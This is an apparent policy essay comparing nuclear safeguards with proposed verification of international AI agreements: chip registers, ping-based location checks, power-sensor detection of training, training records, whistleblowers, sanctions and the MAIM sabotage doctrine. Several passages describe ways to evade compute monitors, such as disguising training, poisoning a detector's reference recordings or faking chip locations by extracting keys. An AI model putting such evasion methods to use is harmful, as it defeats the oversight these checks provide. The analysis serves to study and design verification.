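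On 23 November 2026, António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A secretary-general can propose a framework but cannot oblige states to negotiate one. A year is very short by the standards of nuclear agreements. It might be enough for a declaration or for rules on reporting incidents, but probably not for a treaty with inspectors.

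Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Letting companies sign alongside states suits a technology that companies own, but each signatory still decides for itself whether a test is appropriate and whether to release the model afterwards.

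In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to NIPP, an American defence policy institute. The plan covers international cooperation, technology sharing and governance. The offer of shared technology may attract countries that the American chip rules exclude, whatever they think of the rest of the plan.

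American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents agreed that November to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries.

Developers and national governments therefore still decide how AI is deployed. The shared alerts in the Paris Call would be the easiest of these promises to make binding. Its signatories could define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it, as California and New York already have. They could then invite Google, Meta and the Chinese developers to join on the same terms.

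## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but nobody checks whether they do. Before rival states limited their own AI, they would need verification, which means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, and some idea of what to do if it isn't. Nuclear inspectors have been doing such checks for more than sixty years, and governments have tried many responses to the breaches inspectors found.

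### How nuclear safeguards work

A state that accepts inspection of all its nuclear activities first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, and inspectors compare the drawings with the building to see whether someone could cheat inside a declared site. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of an operator who puts unrecorded uranium into an inspected reactor and removes it once some has turned into plutonium.

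The operator then keeps accounts. At the end of each period, inspectors work out how much material is unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be zero, apart from measurement errors. Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting containers, weighing some of them, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record anyone who moves one.

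The agency bases its goal on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. In an IAEA table, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for waste during manufacture; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium within about a month if it is ready for use in a weapon, and within three months if it is still in used fuel.

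Accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well in a plant that dissolves them. Suppose a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody stole any. Cameras and more frequent measurements reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. The agency says it cannot give absolute assurance, and hopes the risk of early detection will deter states from cheating.

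### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, scientists in other buildings on the same site were working towards a bomb, and Iraq was building enrichment plants that it never declared.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that Iraq had also started a crash program in August 1990 to make a bomb from the enriched reactor fuel they had been counting. Iraq hoped to finish before anyone noticed the fuel was missing, but the war interrupted the work.

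The IAEA's agreement with Iraq had covered all the country's nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors had few ways to look for anything Iraq left out. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol. States that choose to accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

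On such visits, inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared places in Iran in 2019 and 2020, according to the IAEA's director general. The agency later linked the places to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, so its new powers had helped it uncover the work many years too late to stop it.

Even with the protocol, inspectors find it hard to establish that a state is hiding nothing. In 2024, the IAEA worked in 137 states that had both a full agreement and a protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared.

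*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, while the weaker system used in Iraq repeatedly missed secret sites. This is encouraging, but only a few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under the stronger systems, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record.

### How an AI agreement might be checked

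Baker also made an early attempt to apply this experience to AI. The report considers rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips, and argues that governments have managed similar difficulties before. For example, nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy sites are, and the superpowers even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. But governments would first need a way to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data. Baker advises them to start with a limited inspection system that they can expand, as nuclear inspection expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear sites.

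*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and that nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who should have each chip, and where | Possible with existing technology |
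| Data centre inspection | Whether the registered chips are there | Possible now, if the owner admits inspectors |
| Location signals from chips | Whether a chip has left the area where it should be | Demonstrated on Nvidia H100 chips |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Tested on a single chip and in simulations |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs more research and probably new devices |
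| Records of training runs | How a developer trained a model, and how much compute it used | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Satellite and energy data | Where large data centres are, and roughly how much power they use | Researchers already use it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Possible now |

A register is useful only if someone can check where the chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre in Washington. He and his colleagues compared five kinds of check and found that only physical inspection and "ping" checks were reliable and secure enough. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A slower reply doesn't prove that the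 chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay.

In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks did. But ping checks rely on a secret key in each chip to identify it, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

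The US Congress may soon require some check of this kind on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reported on 18 November that legislators were negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. The version Rehman read would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because companies could otherwise move incriminating items before the auditors arrived.

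The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could do the tracking. Foster's account is second-hand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that ping checks have worked in demonstrations on H100s, so the method is at least technically possible.

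### Telling what a chip is doing

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. Researchers have begun to test whether its electricity use can reveal this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip, so that the operator's software could not falsify the readings. Their program used five-second recordings to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, and both from other computing, with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved detector still caught at least 98% of the disguised runs.

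*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a different method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The detector learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in almost nine hours. But it depended on honest reference recordings. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip's software while they made those recordings.

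A frontier model trains on tens of thousands of chips, so inspectors may prefer to put one meter on a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this approach in simulation. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use pulse. The simulated detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. It caught at least 87% of the best-disguised runs over a full day, and in small tests that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute. These results still need to be confirmed at a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar pulse could cause false alarms.

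False alarms would also be common if inspectors monitored many sites. The 87% detection rate comes with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 data centres for a day and one is hiding a training run. On average they would get 0.87 correct alarms and about one false alarm, so an alarm would be right slightly less than half the time. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to send an inspector, but not to impose sanctions.

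Training records would allow a more thorough check. A developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors could then choose an interval at random, repeat that part of the training, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would need a computing centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model.

Inspectors could add up the verified work to see how much computing remained unexplained, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. If a site with 100,000 H100 chips could account for 95% of its work over three months, the missing 5% would be about 11 million hours of chip time. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that would be enough for a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Inspectors would also have to tolerate smaller gaps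 as algorithms improved, a problem the IAEA has not had because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink every year.

Some devices would restrict chips as well as monitor them. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than they need to answer users' questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the data that can enter or leave a small group of, say, 128 chips. The group could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to make sure nobody removed the cap.

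### What staff might report

People who work on a secret project can reveal things that no sensor would detect. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). An international agreement could also protect and reward whistleblowers.

If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A government could lower that chance by hiring only loyal staff, telling fewer people, or threatening their families. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, but such programmes could start with little preparation. They expect that states could get around checks based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

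### What a random check can find

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip on a register. Suppose an operator has secretly diverted 1% of its declared chips. An inspector who picks one at random has a 99% chance of finding it in place. The chance of choosing *n* chips and finding none missing is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an operator has diverted 1% of its registered chips, inspectors who check 299 chips chosen at random from the register have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹) of finding at least one missing. The chance is almost the same whether the register lists 50,000 chips or five million. If the operator has diverted only 0.1%, inspectors need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance of discovery.

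Nuclear inspectors also use random samples, but they usually have to check a much larger share of the items. In a store of 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a thief could take a significant quantity (8 kilograms) by emptying four. Inspectors would have to check 527 containers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. Chips are easier to sample because a large training run needs thousands of them.

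The calculation assumes that inspectors choose each chip at random from the whole register. If they visit only one data centre, they learn little about the others. They must also be able to recognise a fake. If a dummy chip fools them half the time, they need to check 598 chips instead of 299.

Even a perfect sample of registered chips cannot reveal unregistered ones. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If nobody registered those chips, inspectors could check every chip on the register without finding one of them. Iraq's undeclared enrichment plants escaped inspection for the same reason.

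The sample also would not reveal copied weights, because a thief can copy a model without moving any chips and run the copy on other chips that are in their registered locations. A chip register can therefore support a limit on large training runs, but not a promise to keep a finished model from spreading.

### Checking how a model is used

Checking how a model is used is much harder than checking how it is trained. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a harmful request may take one server a few seconds. A power sensor can show that a chip is running a model, but not whether the user is designing a medicine or a nerve agent. Inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model and be able to examine what people asked it.

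Developers already scan users' requests for some forbidden purposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using the same method to detect banned AI research. Adding another forbidden subject would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered every request would be very difficult. Developers would also have to protect their customers' privacy, and few governments would let a rival read their officials' questions.

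Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely guarded data centre and monitoring everything that happens there. This could work for a hosted model that has never leaked, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

Checking military use would be even harder. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, for instance, they used a neutron detector to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from a permitted type that looked the same. But two drones with identical parts can run different software, so that only one requires a human to approve each attack. An operator could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

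Governments would probably try to exempt military networks. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, because a state can withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarines. A US-Chinese agreement might therefore limit the size of training runs years before it could limit what either military does with a finished model.

### Referral, sanctions and withdrawal

In 2005, the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its inspection agreement, and the following February it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The council imposed sanctions from December 2006, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

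Sanctions helped bring Iran to a deal in 2015, in which it accepted strict limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. The earlier UN sanctions came back into force in September 2025, as the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA board noted. A state is less likely to accept limits in return for sanctions relief if it expects the other side to take the relief away.

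North Korea got the bomb even though inspectors caught it early. In 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted on one occasion. Laboratory samples pointed to several extractions, so the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

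In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 left the treaty, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. UN sanctions have hurt its economy but have not made it disarm. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

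North Korea's first test came more than 13 years after inspectors noticed the discrepancy, and the freeze accounted for eight of those years. A government that discovered a forbidden AI project might have only months to respond. Relying on sanctions that take years to work would be risky, so members of an AI agreement would need to settle the first steps in advance. These could include an inspection within days of an alarm and an immediate halt to chip sales if the state refused the inspection. Other members could also cut off its access to their hosted models, but they could not take back chips it already had.

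Another proposal is to build the penalty into the chips. The version from Al Ramiah and colleagues includes licences that a chip needs to keep working. Whoever issued the licences could stop a violator without a blockade or an attack, but could also shut down another country's hospitals and banks if these relied on the same chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

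### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Some governments have attacked nuclear programmes instead of waiting for sanctions to work. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed perhaps 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, though Iran soon replaced them. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks began a day after the IAEA board again declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Before the attacks, inspectors calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026). That stockpile contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would normally enrich it further to make a weapon.

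The bombing seriously damaged the plants but also made the uranium harder to trace. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, but not to the bombed ones. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). A second war began on 28 February. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, notes that the IAEA then stopped its verification work in Iran. In June the agency said it could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026).

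The attacks probably delayed any Iranian bomb, since Iran lost much of its equipment. But before June 2025 the world knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was, and a year later it no longer did. An attack on a data centre could leave even more doubt, because the owner might have copied an AI model's weights to another country beforehand.

### New START

An agreement can also end without anyone breaking its main limits. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaking the inspection terms, and Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits.

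The treaty stayed legally in force through all this until it expired in February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021, and they had not negotiated a successor.

Negotiators on AI may want a short-term agreement because the technology changes so fast, but they would risk losing all its limits if relations were bad when it came up for renewal. They could instead let the agreement run indefinitely, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and set a date only for revising its numerical limits.

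### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the threat of sabotage. If one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, its rivals would have reason to fear that it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

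The proposal sets out a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying on the rival's developers, then secretly interfere with training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases. They doubt that a state could protect a data centre by building it underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and leave the project open to sabotage throughout.

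MAIM has more in common with Israel's attacks on reactors than with nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a country attacks first, based on what it believes a rival is about to achieve, instead of retaliating after an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction. It therefore needs much better intelligence.

Hatz notes that critics of nuclear comparisons often stress that AI is digital and hard to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what it is training. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spies can learn this from the developers, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would let them spy on most companies. That is plausible for today's companies, but a government project could be harder to spy on because it could use isolated networks and far fewer people. A spy who gets in might also choose to steal the model rather than destroy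 it, which would give two states the dangerous technology instead of none.

Fast progress makes it harder to detect a breach in time. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research without people, which they think could make research ten times faster. At that rate, a rival that took three months to discover such a project would be two and a half years behind.

The line a state must not cross is even less clear, because AI has no measurement like uranium enrichment to distinguish an ordinary model from a bid for dominance. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading developers, so a state considering an attack would have to decide how much was too much. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining thresholds is difficult and has no purely technical solution. They want states to explain their thresholds to one another in advance, and to open data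 centres to inspection so that rivals can identify ordinary services and leave them alone. A government might still set its threshold low out of caution and attack a project that its rival considered ordinary.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting escalation by using cyberattacks before missiles and building data centres far from cities. They also argue that some sabotage would be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults in a training run, which would reduce the diplomatic damage. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a state that blames a software fault will start again. An attack that the victim recognises is a clearer warning but is more likely to provoke retaliation.

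The nuclear record gives little reason for confidence here. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed them. In 1969, after China had tested the bomb, the Soviet Union reportedly considered striking China's nuclear sites but decided against it. The United States and China would each be threatening a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since a state facing a rival's superintelligence might also fear for its survival. If so, leaders may well consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it.

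That makes MAIM a useful warning to a government planning a secret crash programme, but a poor basis for an agreement. Its supporters have not shown that a state could detect such a programme in time, or stop it without risking a war. Governments could adopt the inspections and agreed thresholds without the threat of sabotage. They could also set up a direct line between Washington and Beijing for AI emergencies, so that neither side mistook a failed training run or an accidental cyberattack for the start of a larger attack.
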